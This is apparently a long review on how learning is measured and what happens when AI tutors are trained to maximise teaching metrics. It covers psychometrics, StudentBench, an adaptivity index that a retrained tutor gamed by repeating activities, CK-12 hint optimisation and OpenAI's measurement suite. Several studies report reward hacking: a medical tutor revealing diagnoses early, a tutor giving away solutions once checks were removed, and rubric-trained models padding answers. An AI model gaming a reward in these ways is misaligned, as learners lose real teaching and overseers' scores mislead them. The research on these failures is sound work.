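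Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, objected to the traditional view that validity has three separate and interchangeable types, based on a test's content, its relationship to an external criterion, and the construct it is meant to measure. On his account, maths teachers' approval of the questions or a correlation between scores and exam results would not be enough to show that a platform's test is valid. The platform would also have to consider the social consequences of using the scores.

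Both threats exist even without optimisation. An optimisation loop would make them worse by searching for whatever raises the score, so a measure also needs what some call optimisation validity, which means it keeps tracking learning while the score is being optimised.

### Item response theory and reliability

Raw percentages have another weakness, which is that they depend on how hard the questions were. Item response theory, the standard approach in large testing programmes, estimates the pupil's ability and the difficulty of each question separately. Its three-parameter version is:

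P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- P(correct) is the probability that the pupil answers the question correctly.
- θ (theta) is the pupil's ability, on a scale where 0 is usually the average.
- b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises as ability increases.
- c is the chance of success for a pupil of very low ability, who is mostly guessing.
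- e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

For a choice between two decimals, c would be about 0.5. If a = 1 and a pupil of average ability meets a question of average difficulty (θ = b = 0), the formula gives a chance of success of 0.5 + 0.5/2, or 75%. On a much easier question with b = −2, the same pupil has a 94% chance. A loop that swapped the first question for the second would raise the success rate by 19 percentage points, but the estimate of θ would stay roughly the same because the model accounts for difficulty. Replacing the percentage with θ would block one of the simplest ways to inflate a score, provided someone had already estimated the difficulties from a suitable group of pupils. It would not block a hint that gives away the answer, because the extra correct answers would raise the estimate of θ.

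The formula also fits the decimals example badly. It assumes that no pupil does worse than guessing, but longer-is-larger pupils were right only 1% of the time on 0.8 and 0.75, when guessing would have given them 50%. It also assumes that a single ability explains the answers, so if two questions have the same values of a and c, the same one must be harder for everybody. But longer-is-larger pupils found 0.75 and 0.5 much easier than 0.8 and 0.75, while shorter-is-larger pupils found 0.75 and 0.5 much harder. An engineer could fit the model with downloaded software and get a precise θ for each pupil that concealed these misconceptions. A specialist would check the fit first, and might choose a model that sorts pupils by type of error.

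The classical theory of testing gives reliability a formula. It treats a pupil's observed score as a true score plus random error, so that:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

typical error in one score = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

If a test has a standard deviation of 10 marks and a reliability of 0.9, the typical error in a pupil's score is 3.2 marks. The difference between two such scores has a typical error of 4.5 marks, so a pupil who gains four marks may not have improved at all. Longer tests are usually more reliable, but test designers can use item response theory to choose questions that suit each pupil, which can reduce the number needed. Truong and colleagues cite an adaptive reading test that reached a reliability of 0.9 with 75 questions, compared with 125 when questions were selected at random.

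High reliability does not make an invalid measure valid. A pupil who thinks longer decimals are larger would score full marks on ten pairs like 0.65 and 0.3, and would do so again next week, so the result would be very consistent. The risk of mistaking reliability for validity is particularly high on platforms because they have so many users. Averaging over 100,000 pupils removes nearly all the random error but does not reduce the error shared by pupils with the same misconception.

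### Comparing work that has no answer key

Suppose the platform instead asks pupils to explain to a classmate why 0.8 is larger than 0.65. A marking scheme could award points for mentioning tenths or drawing a diagram, but a pupil might do both and still give a confusing explanation. Comparative judgement doesn't use a marking scheme. In RM Compare's description of its own version, judges see two pieces of work at a time and decide which is better overall. Software combines many of these decisions into a ranking and selects the next pairs to make each comparison as informative as possible.

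The usual calculation is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each piece of work a quality score q:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q_A − q_B)))

It has the same logistic form as item response theory, with the rival piece's score in place of the question's difficulty. If A and B have equal scores, a judge is equally likely to choose either. If their scores differ by one, a judge will choose the higher-scoring piece 73% of the time, and if they differ by two, 88%. The software finds the scores that best fit all the judges' choices.

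RM Compare suggests using the method to check a platform's own data. Judges could compare work by students who had an AI tool with work by students who did not, without knowing which was which, to see whether the platform's apparent gains showed up. This would be useful for essays and projects, where multiple-choice tests measure too little. However, averaging across judges removes only their individual quirks, so the ranking will still be biased if most of them favour longer or neater explanations. The scores are also relative, so a ranking of this year's work cannot show that it is better than last year's unless the judges compare some pieces from both years. Collecting the judgements takes expert time, which explains the interest in whether AI judges agree with human ones.

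*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) used the Bradley–Terry model to rank AI tutors by the quality of their lesson plans. Fifty-one expert tutors made 2,028 paired reviews, each comparing plans that two AI systems had written for the same student. The rankings clearly separated most of the systems, but differences were much harder to see when the study measured what students learned from the tutors.

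### Judging AI tutors by what students gain

StudentBench used questions modelled on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. In summer 2026, 2,383 adults, most of them aged 18 to 24, took a 27-question test in maths or verbal reasoning, and then a second test after an hour-long session. The researchers randomly assigned them to spend that hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or in a control group that watched unrelated videos. There were 13 AI tutors for each subject. The company Handshake AI funded the study.

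Former writers of GRE questions helped create two matched versions of each test. About half the students took one version first and the rest started with the other, so that a difference in difficulty would not look like learning. The AI tutors were instructed to maximise scores on the second test, but neither they nor the human tutors could see its questions. The second test was therefore a held-out measure, though the researchers were comparing finished tutors and did not run an optimisation loop against it.

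The students with human tutors happened to start with lower scores, averaging 45% in maths against 50% for the AI group. Students who start lower have more room to improve, and some scored low only through bad luck on the first test. A simple comparison of gains would therefore have favoured the human tutors. Northcutt and colleagues adjusted for this with a regression:

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x² + τ + error

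Here y is a student's second score, x is the first score, and τ is the effect of the student's condition relative to the control group. The β terms describe how second scores usually depend on first scores, and the squared term allows that relationship to curve. Adjusting for first scores lowered the average gain of students with human tutors from 15.6 percentage points to 14.9. The control group gained 7.8 points without tutoring. Students with AI tutoring gained 6.2 points more than the control group, or between one and two more correct answers out of 27, and students with human tutors gained 7.0 points more.

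To test whether AI and human tutors were equally good, the researchers set bounds of 0.25 standard deviations of learning gain in either direction, equal to 4.09 percentage points, and required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between them. Finding no significant difference would not have been enough, because small or noisy studies often miss real differences. The estimated difference was 0.58 points in favour of human tutors, with an interval from 2.18 points in their favour to 1.03 points in favour of AI. The results met the test for maths and for both subjects combined, but not for verbal reasoning, where human tutors led by 2.19 points and the interval extended beyond the bound.

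Whether this counts as "equivalent" depends on the bounds. Northcutt and colleagues took the figure of 0.25 from earlier research on reading and psychological treatments. A gap of 4.09 points would be 58% of what human tutoring added to the control group's gain, and a teacher might reasonably consider a loss of that size unacceptable. The interval the researchers found is narrower and rules out a loss of more than about a third, at least on their main model.

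That interval is less reliable than the number of students suggests. Only 140 of the sessions had human tutors, and 102 of those formed a single connected group because tutors taught several students and some students took both subjects. The calculation had 1.59 effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information it could use. Excluding students who took both subjects raised this to 7.44, and the combined result still held. A different check, with no adjustment for starting scores, did not establish equivalence in either subject.

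The study also found no reliable differences between the 12 AI tutors that taught both subjects (p = 0.755), despite the experts' clear preferences among their lesson plans. A better plan may make little difference in an hour, but real differences could also easily have gone unnoticed, because with about 160 students per tutor, each average gain was uncertain by more than two points either way. In maths, students whose AI tutors replied faster sent more messages, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more practice problems gained more. The researchers did not randomly vary any of these activities and found no such significant links in verbal reasoning, so these results do not give engineers good grounds for making message counts the success criterion.

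StudentBench gave its second test straight after the tutoring, so it did not measure how much students remembered later. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that AI models may be out of date by the time a retention study is ready. The control group did no practice problems, so the trial also cannot separate the benefit of an AI tutor from that of an hour's practice. Stacey's research on decimals, which retested the same pupils for up to four years, suggests what a single test can miss. About 10% of the pupils who qualified as apparent experts failed to qualify at their next test, and she estimates that around 20% had reached that level without lasting understanding, for example by applying a rule correctly once and then forgetting it.

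## What happens when a sound teaching metric becomes the training target?

Specialists usually validate a measure on people or tutors that have not been trained to score well on it. An AI system trained to maximise the measure may teach in ways the specialists never examined. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, tested this at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university. They turned established learning theories into a numerical score for tutoring, trained a language model to maximise it, and asked educators to judge the resulting lesson plans. The educators' ratings fell even though the score rose.

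### The Pedagogical Adaptivity Index

The researchers wanted to measure how well a tutor adapts its teaching to the learner. Each test case is a story of 80 to 120 words about one learner. The story implies five conditions: what the learner already knows, how far they have progressed, whether they study with a guide, in a group or alone, how demanding their goal is, and what kind of subject they are studying. The tutor plans a sequence of five learning activities. For each activity, it makes five choices, each from four options, and briefly describes each one.

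| Decision | Options | Theory behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Content complexity | Foundational exposition, structured explanation, analytical treatment, critical-advanced engagement | Vygotsky on the gap between what learners can do alone and with help |
| Cognitive task | Representation building, iterative practice, contextual bridging, connective synthesis | Piaget on how learners build and revise mental schemas |
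| Support | Directive guidance, complementary support, facilitative coaching, autonomy-supportive help | Wood, Bruner and Ross on scaffolding |
| Engagement | Receptive, manipulative, generative, collaborative | Chi and Wylie on passive and active study |
| Disciplinary approach | Procedural, empirical, interpretive, design-based | Kuhn, and Becher and Trowler, on how disciplines differ |

Only the choices count towards the score. Before scoring any tutor, the researchers fixed eleven tables that give each option a value between −1 and +1 under a particular condition. A decision's score is the average of its values in the two or three tables that apply. For a novice who studies alone, directive guidance scores +1.0 in both relevant tables. Autonomy-supportive help gets +0.5 because the learner is alone but −1.0 because the learner is a novice, which averages to −0.25. The index is the average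 of all 25 decision scores.

They first audited Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 2,000 cases. It averaged +0.29, and 96% of its plans scored between 0 and +0.5. Random choices would have averaged about +0.18, so by this index Gemini adapted its teaching only weakly. It did worst at deciding how much support to give, where it beat random choice by 0.04.

### Training a tutor to score higher

Google does not release Gemini's weights, so the researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, instead. They worked out the highest-scoring option for every decision in 589 cases, then fine-tuned Qwen to reproduce those answers. The accompanying descriptions came from a bank of 100 stock phrases, with five wordings for each option.

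Changing models could have affected the results, so the comparison also included the original Qwen, before training. On the 30 cases where Gemini had scored lowest, Qwen averaged 0.059 and Gemini 0.051. The two models also repeated the same option about equally often.

Thirty-one educators then rated plans for those 30 cases and for the eight on which Gemini had scored highest. Each educator rated the plans for eight cases from 1 to 5, for overall fit and for each type of decision, in two rounds several weeks apart. Gemini wrote all the plans in the first round. In the second, plans from the retrained Qwen replaced Gemini's in the 30 low-scoring cases, while the plans for the other eight cases stayed the same. The educators did not know about the index or which plans had changed.

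| | Index before | Index after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 corrected cases | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 unchanged cases | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The educators had probably not just become harsher, because their ratings of the unchanged cases held steady. Their ratings of the corrected plans fell for all five types of decision, even though each type had improved on the index.

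When the educators named each plan's weakest aspect, monotony emerged as a new complaint. Two people independently coded a sample of the comments and found this complaint in 19% to 25% of those about the retrained tutor's plans, and in at most 3% of those about the originals. The complaint was accurate, because for each type of decision, the retrained tutor had chosen the same option in all five activities.

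### Why repetition gets the highest score

Suppose that f(x) is the index's score for an activity x with a particular learner. A plan's score is then:

score = [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + f(x₃) + f(x₄) + f(x₅)] / 5

Let x* be an activity with the highest possible score. Each of the five terms is at most f(x*), so their average is too. A plan that uses x* five times scores exactly f(x*), so no plan can beat it.

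The support scores for a novice studying alone show the effect. The second plan below withdraws help gradually, from directive guidance to complementary support, then coaching, and finally autonomy.

| Support plan | Activity 1 | Activity 2 | Activity 3 | Activity 4 | Activity 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive guidance throughout | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | **+1.00** |
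| Help withdrawn gradually | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | **+0.30** |

The proof assumes that the index scores each activity separately and that the learner stays the same throughout. It doesn't depend on the values in the eleven tables, so repetition would still have been an optimal plan even if wiser experts had changed every number.

Options sometimes tie for the highest score. For an informed learner whose goal is to apply or analyse ideas, structured explanation and analytical treatment both score +0.75, so a tutor could alternate between them without losing marks. But the index never gives extra marks for variety, and the researchers' training answers repeated one option throughout.

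Stories about gamed metrics usually involve a loophole. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes a medical tutor that began revealing diagnoses early when its reward depended on students reaching the right one. The index's highest-scoring plan follows directly from averaging, without any such loophole. Some measures of marking criteria have a similar weakness. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) warns that a system rewarded for the average relevance of its criteria can raise that average by merging several criteria into one.

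Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz say that the rubrics used to evaluate and train AI tutors commonly score each move separately and average the results. The proof would cover those rubrics if they also hold the learner fixed. It does not cover the method in *PEARL* (2026), which trains a tutor with an AI judge that reads the whole conversation and could in principle penalise repetition.

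### The same plan for every learner

The researchers next tested the retrained model on 200 cases it had not seen. It chose the same option for every decision in all 200. Its average index was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the original Qwen.

The original model had varied the type of cognitive task between learners, but the retrained one prescribed iterative practice to all 200. The score for that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04, about what an uninformed choice would earn. Although the tutor had stopped adapting the type of task, the average index of adaptation still rose because gains on the other four decisions outweighed this loss.

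The test materials probably contributed. The right task depends partly on the learner's stage of progress, which the stories barely conveyed. Gemini identified the stage correctly from the story 38.5% of the time and Qwen 32.5%, while always choosing the most common stage would have been right 32% of the time. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did no better than Gemini. An AI model had written the stories, and they had passed a check that they matched their assigned conditions. In evidence-centred design terms, the task lacked the information its scoring rules relied on.

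The researchers calculated the best-scoring answers and trained Qwen to imitate them, so its repetition on the training cases was almost guaranteed. An optimisation loop that tried one edit at a time might have stopped earlier, although every edit that replaced a weaker activity with the best one would still have raised the score.

### Two attempted repairs

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz first tried training on more varied answers. They corrected one type of decision at a time and left the others unchanged. On the training cases, the original Qwen scored about +0.19 and the fully corrected model +0.40. Models corrected only for content, task or support scored +0.20, +0.24 and +0.25 respectively, and the model corrected only for engagement scored +0.10. They conclude that almost all of the possible gain lies in repetitive plans.

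This comparison favours the fully corrected model, which was trained on all five decisions, while each of the others was trained on only one. One would expect the others to gain less even if variety did not reduce the gain. The educators also did not rate the varied plans, so they might have preferred a tutor with a modest gain on the index and varied activities.

The other repair let the learner change. The researchers rescored the existing plans as if the learner moved up a stage every two activities and became informed by the third. The corrected plans' advantage over the originals shrank from 0.37 to 0.07. When the learner progressed faster or slower, the advantage ranged from −0.02 to +0.15, so the index never scored the plans that the educators preferred clearly higher. Changes in the new scores also did not correspond to changes in the ratings.

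The support scores may explain why. If the novice becomes informed at the third activity, directive guidance throughout scores +0.70, and withdrawing help gradually scores +0.60. The highest-scoring plan, at +0.85, gives directive guidance for two activities and then switches abruptly to full autonomy. Constant directive guidance no longer scores highest, but it still beats the gradual withdrawal that scaffolding theory recommends, because the index still scores each activity without regard to the one before it. The researchers did not train a model on this version, so nobody knows what kind of teaching it would produce.

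### Doubts about the ratings

The educators may have disliked the generic descriptions as well as the repetition. The retrained model copied 748 of its 750 descriptions word for word from the bank of stock phrases. In the original plans, 21% of the words in the descriptions also appeared in the learner's story, compared with 3% in the new plans. The new plans averaged 2.2 when raters complained of monotony and 3.2 when they did not, which is still well below the original 4.46. Some raters may have noticed the repetition without mentioning it, but the generic descriptions could also explain much of the fall. A fairer test would combine the corrected choices with descriptions written for each learner.

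No educator rated the original Qwen's plans. Its scores and level of repetition matched Gemini's, and its descriptions referred to the learner about as often, so Gemini is a reasonable stand-in. Educators might still have found the original Qwen's plans worse. The raters all had education degrees and were graduate students on a programme about AI and education. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz acknowledge that serving teachers might judge differently. The 30 corrected cases were also among the training cases.

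A more basic problem is that the ratings did not track the index even before the training. Educators gave the Gemini plans that scored lowest on the index 4.46 and those that scored highest 4.39, which is no real difference. They rated 90% of the plans 4 or 5 and showed no measurable agreement about which were better. Perhaps they rated too generously to reveal real differences. Or perhaps the index never measured what educators mean by well-adapted teaching. If so, it was a doubtful measure before anyone optimised for it, and its failure as a target is less surprising.

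No learner followed these plans either. StudentBench found that experts clearly preferred some lesson plans to others, but that the preferred plans did not lead to reliably different learning. The fall from 4.46 to 3.03 is therefore evidence about educators' opinions of the teaching, and only indirectly about learning. The repetition proof does not depend on the ratings. Its practical lesson assumes only that a learner who is making progress should not get the same kind of activity five times with the same amount of help.

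### Learning theory was not enough

This result complicates the argument that experts must choose the target. People who knew the learning sciences well designed the index, and a recognised theory supported each of its five decisions, but the plan that scored best contradicts one of those theories. The researchers explain, before presenting the index, that support counts as scaffolding only if the tutor gradually withdraws it.

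The researchers left out the learner's progress on purpose. Their field usually makes such theories measurable by scoring each decision against a fixed description of the learner, and they wanted to find out what harm this simplification does when the measure becomes a target. The study can be read as a demonstration that expert content in a standard format can fail. Other experts who use the format may not have asked what happens when the measure becomes a target.

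The usual validity checks would not have helped much. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and produced a checklist for construct validity. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz believe that their index would do well on it. They argue that specialists establish validity by studying existing behaviour, but optimisation pushes a system towards the highest possible score, where there may be no existing behaviour to study. The index lacked what they call optimisation validity.

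Kane's approach already allows for this, since a tutoring index might be good enough to compare existing tutors but unfit for training new ones. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) also lists coaching and teaching to the test among the long-recognised risks of human testing. But even a heavily coached pupil has to answer the questions, and testing specialists do not routinely ask what a perfect score would look like.

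Anyone who understood the formula could have worked out the best-scoring plan in a few minutes, and a teacher shown its five identical activities would have objected. One of the researchers' design rules for benchmarks is to publish the best-scoring answer. Finding that answer takes some mathematics, and seeing what is wrong with it takes some teaching experience, so the experts who set a target should probably include someone who understands optimisation. Engineers are more likely than psychometricians to have that knowledge.

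More careful scoring would not have fixed the index either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer medical questions, rewarding it according to lists of criteria. Quality suffered even when a fairly accurate AI model checked the criteria. Three leading AI models judging the answers preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of questions when given the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. In a sample of the criteria that the team classified, about 90% of the weight went to things an answer should include and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Better verification could confirm that an answer met the criteria, but it could not add the missing ones.

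### Why gains carried over in ParetoRSI-Gym

Optimising a proxy measure sometimes works. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), the outcome depends on how the gap between the measure and the true goal is distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three possibilities. If extreme differences in the goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure, choosing higher scores keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, pushing the score further becomes useless, then harmful. A platform's owners will seldom know in advance which case applies.

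*PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an example with better results, gave AI agents a task similar to Karpathy's autoresearch. Each agent had five rounds to improve a small language model in maths, science, medicine, finance and code by choosing its training data. After each round, the agent saw the model's scores and answers on a set of proxy questions. At the end, the researchers tested the model on questions the agent had never seen.

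The experiment used three agents on three models and measured the held-out performance of the version with the best proxy score from each run. With the best agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 5, held-out scores rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 9.2%. With the other two agents, they changed by +0.6 and −0.3 points. Scores in medicine and code improved most, while maths scores usually fell. Part of the largest gain, from 23.7% to 38.5% in medicine, came from a model learning to end its answers with an option letter.

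Further rounds did not always help either. In 24 of 45 combinations of agent, model and subject, the model from the final round did worse than the one with the best proxy score. When a person chose which of the collected data to use for training, the average result was about the same as the best agent's on one model, one point higher on another and nearly seven points higher on the third.

The proxy here was much closer to the goal than the tutoring index was. A model with a perfect score would answer every question correctly, which is roughly what the researchers wanted. But a model could also reach that score by memorising the answers, so the system rejected training data that overlapped with the test questions.

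Damage also tended to show up in the scores. In one run, Claude Code chose short worked solutions because they used less of its data allowance, and the model's maths score fell by 20.1 points. The agent saw the drop, switched to longer solutions and recovered the loss in the next round. In the tutoring study, repetition raised the score, so an agent monitoring the index would have had no reason to change its approach.

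The amount of optimisation differed too. Wang and colleagues' agents had five attempts and made modest gains, while the tutoring study trained directly on the highest-scoring answers. With hundreds of attempts, the agents might have found ways to raise their proxy scores without improving what those scores were meant to measure.

Finally, ParetoRSI-Gym's held-out test was easier to pass than it sounds, because in four of the five subjects (all but code) the held-out questions came from the same benchmark as the proxy questions. The tutoring index would have passed such a test, since it also rose on 200 unseen cases. Its failure appeared only on two different measures, the educators' ratings and a count of repeated choices. A platform that sets aside some of its own quiz questions can check whether pupils' gains extend to similar questions, but it needs a separate measure of learning to check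 whether the quiz was a good target.

### A tutor rewarded for success on a new problem

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, used a reward closer to learning. At ETH Zurich, they trained AI tutors to help a simulated student, itself a small language model, with maths problems. After each conversation, the student model tried a new problem that needed the same method, and could see its own earlier messages but not the tutor's. The main part of the reward was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

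gain = (success rate after − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before)

Training rewarded the tutor when the student improved and penalised it if an AI judge found that it had made a factual error or given away the solution. In an experiment with the smallest tutor, removing both checks raised the share of conversations in which it gave away the solution from 31% to 61%, while the student's gain stayed almost the same (0.25 with the checks and 0.23 without).

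Most independent measures of teaching improved after training. On one set of maths conversations, an automated scorer preferred the largest tutor's replies to those of human teachers 82% of the time before training and 89% after. On conversations from Eedi, the rate fell from 84% to 82%. In simulated conversations, the tutor asked students to justify their reasoning in 22% of its moves, up from 9%, although this was not part of the reward. These results come from automated scorers and simulated students, so they do not show that children would learn more.

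After training, the tutor no longer set the student any independent work, which is how a human teacher withdraws support. Each training conversation covered a single problem, followed immediately by the test, so the tutor earned no reward for preparing a student to manage alone over several problems. The learner in this experiment did change, and the test used a new problem, but the reward was still measured too early for gradually withdrawing support to increase it.

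## What are learning platforms and AI tutors told to maximise?

A platform that optimises its teaching must define its target using data its software can record. CK-12, an American non-profit, offers millions of students free textbooks and practice questions. It had several hints for most questions and wanted to know which hints worked. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes how CK-12 and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University chose a measure to maximise.

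### CK-12's seven measures

When a student gets a practice question wrong, CK-12's software asks the student to try again, sometimes without help but otherwise with one piece of it. The help may be a short hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of key words, the first letter of the answer or the removal of one answer choice. Human experts wrote all the material. For several months in 2022 and 2023, the software picked from these options at random so the researchers could compare their effects fairly. They collected data from about a million students in six science courses and evaluated 43,355 "assistance actions", counting each option for each question separately.

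The system's designers said that they mainly wanted to increase students' knowledge and engagement. With the help of domain experts, the researchers listed seven stand-ins that the software could calculate:

- whether the student's second try at the question is correct
- the student's ability, which item response theory estimates from first answers to every question in the practice session
- whether the student reaches the session's target of ten correct answers
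- the share of later questions that the student gets right first time
- whether the student gets the very next question right
- the student's average response time on later questions
- how confident the student feels at the end, on a three-point scale

They built the reward from two of these:

reward = 0.4 × second-try success + 0.6 × ability

Second-try success is 1 if the student corrects the answer and 0 if not, while ability is a score on an open-ended scale. Under the weights, a rise of 10 percentage points in second-try success adds as much to the reward as a rise of 0.067 in ability. Because the units differ, the 60% weight on ability does not mean that ability makes up 60% of the reward. Schmucker and colleagues wanted the help students receive to keep them engaged by getting them past the current question, and to teach them something they can use on other questions.

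### Help that fixes one question may do less for the rest

One biology question was about proteins attached to a single side of a cell membrane. After reading a lesson paragraph that nearly gave the answer, 77% of students got it right on the second try. After a hint explaining that "mono-" means single, 69% did, but those students finished the session with a higher average ability estimate (0.195 against 0.088). The formula scores the hint higher, at 0.394 against 0.363. Each ability estimate has a margin of error of 0.12, so this result could easily be due to chance.

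The researchers found the same pattern across 178 biology questions where the choice of help appeared to affect ability. For each question, they used part of the data to find which help did best on a given target, then checked the results on the rest.

| Target used to choose the help | Second try correct | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 50.1% | 0.146 |
| Second-try success | 67.2% | 0.250 |
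| Ability | 60.6% | 0.332 |
| Combined reward | 63.7% | 0.332 |

Optimising only for success on the second try gave up some of the possible gain in ability. The combined reward kept that gain and lost only a few points of second-try success, so the researchers and domain experts chose a weight of 0.4 after trying eleven weights from 0 to 1. But the ability figures are uncertain by about 0.11 either way, and the 178 questions came from a search through 1,336. At the 5% significance level the team used, about 67 of them could have been found by chance.

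A platform may not have enough data to use a better target that experts recommend. Here, the experts' formula made little difference for most questions. The best and worst help for a biology question typically differed by about half a standard deviation in second-try success but only 0.16 in ability. By the usual rule for sample sizes, detecting the ability difference takes about nine times as many students. Even with hundreds of students per hint, the team often could not tell which one was best for ability. Its algorithm therefore used the combined reward only where the data showed a significant advantage, and otherwise maximised second-try success. Across all 1,336 questions, the combined reward produced an average ability of 0.104, against 0.101 for second-try success alone.

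The results also show how hard it is to predict which help will work. On the membrane question, a hint about the word "integral" and a set of definitions both led to fewer correct second tries than no help. Schmucker and colleagues found that a substantial number of the expert-written options did no better than asking students to try again. Among about 7,500 options, they found only four for which tailoring the help to the student significantly improved any measure.

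### The test in 166,000 practice sessions

In spring and summer 2023, CK-12 randomly assigned practice sessions to receive either the optimised help or randomly chosen help. Over more than 166,000 sessions, the optimised help did better on every outcome in all six courses. Schmucker and colleagues report that second-attempt correctness rose by 5.2% to 15.0%, depending on the course. Their detailed results differ slightly, showing rises of 4.0 to 9.8 percentage points, or 7.6% to 16.8% in relative terms. The share of sessions in which students reached ten correct answers rose by 1.1 to 4.3 points.

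Ability estimates also rose in every course, but the published margins of error imply gains of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. These gains are still the more encouraging result because they depend on students' first answers, not their retries after receiving help. The gains were small, but the change cost little once the system was running. The comparison group received random help, so the trial does not show whether the algorithm beats a teacher who picks a hint for each question.

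Some of the help the algorithm chose looks like shortcuts an optimiser might find. It chose to remove an option for 27% of the multiple-choice biology questions and to show the answer's first letter for about a third of the biology questions with typed answers. If a student has already ruled out one of four options, removing another raises the chance of a lucky guess from one in three to one in two. Students may still learn from having fewer possibilities to consider, and their ability also counts towards the reward. But for many questions the algorithm fell back on second-try success, which doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from understanding.

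Both terms of the reward come from a single practice session, so it does not measure whether students remember anything the next day. CK-12 would need a later test to know how much of the improvement lasts. Most of the questions test recall, so a higher ability score is weak evidence that students can explain an idea or use it in an experiment. Engagement is one of the designers' two aims, but the formula accounts for it only by assuming that students who correct their mistakes will keep going.

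### OpenAI's measurement suite

In March 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a much broader system that would follow students for months. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) introduces the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which the company created with Estonia's University of Tartu and Stanford University's SCALE Initiative. It has five components:

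1. **System instructions** tell the model in ordinary language how to teach.
2. **Learning interaction classifiers** look through students' conversations, without identifying details, for "learning moments" and label features such as engagement and the correction of errors.
3. **Learning quality graders** score each of those moments on whether the learner achieved their objective and how well the exchange followed good teaching practice.
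4. **Longitudinal learning graders** track how the same learner's conversations change over time, including their persistence and how they plan and monitor their work.
5. **Standardised measures** from outside providers test general abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after a period of access to ChatGPT.

Schools can also contribute exam scores, classroom observations and attendance records.

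These components provide different kinds of evidence. The classifiers and graders assess what students type to ChatGPT, so a student who works through a problem on paper could look less persistent than one who keeps asking for hints. A learner's goal may also be to finish an essay by tonight, which a conversation can achieve without teaching anything. The standardised measures come closer to an independent test, but they cover critical thinking and memory rather than knowledge of a subject such as chemistry. The suite depends on exam scores from schools to measure subject knowledge.

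OpenAI also wants to "create a mechanism to improve models based on those outcomes", but it did not specify which measures would guide that work. The graders would be the most convenient choice because they can score every conversation, but Goodhart's law would then apply to their scores. School exams could serve as a held-out measure if the company kept them out of training.

### The study mode trial and the wait for results from Estonia

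The suite grew out of a trial of study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides students through a topic instead of just giving answers. OpenAI wrote the mode's instructions with teachers, scientists and pedagogy specialists. More than 300 college students preparing for neuroscience and microeconomics exams took part. The researchers assigned them to either one of two versions of study mode or ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI-generated overviews switched off.

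In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher than the comparison group. In neuroscience they scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI says that technical and onboarding problems reduced some students' study time in neuroscience. OpenAI compared everyone who was offered study mode, including those who didn't use it, with everyone who was not. That is the right comparison for a school deciding whether to provide the tool, since some students will always ignore it.

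The company was still analysing the data when it published these figures. It concluded that a single exam was too narrow a measure, because short-term recall might improve while persistence or creative problem-solving got worse. That concern is reasonable, but if a study tracks motivation, engagement, persistence, planning and recall, one of them may well improve by chance. Researchers therefore need to name the main outcome before they see the results.

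OpenAI planned to validate the suite over several months with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* pointed out that the launch came without long-term results. At the start of the next school year, OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* called the evidence on AI and learning "early and mixed" and said that Tartu and Stanford were still working with the company on new measures. It also mentioned a Bocconi University study in which AI improved the quality of students' work. That finding is about performance with AI. SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* notes that the announcement gave no details of the study's sample or method.

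In November 2026, OpenAI's *Closing the AI guidance gap in education* introduced a report on the company's work with governments in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, says the report still contained no measurements of learning. The figures from Estonia's national programme, AI Leap, covered use and opinion. Of 828 teachers surveyed, 794 had used AI in their work. The programme's learning app for students scored 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction among 182 respondents, with far more critics than enthusiasts.

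OpenAI's own report states that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. It advises governments to require independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse. Estonia has already commissioned an outside analysis of the risks of its AI Leap programme, including the programme's reliance on technology partners. AI Leap has published this analysis, by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, but a risk analysis does not measure whether students are learning.

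### Should a vendor define learning?

RM Compare describes the suite as a bid to define how people measure learning with AI, and therefore what will count as learning. It expects words to gradually come to mean whatever the software can detect. Engagement could come to mean activity in a log, even if the student is only clicking through hints. Creativity could come to mean whatever a model rates as novel, and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) could come to mean only the self-explanation that a system can read. Teachers would then respond to dashboards built on someone else's theory of learning.

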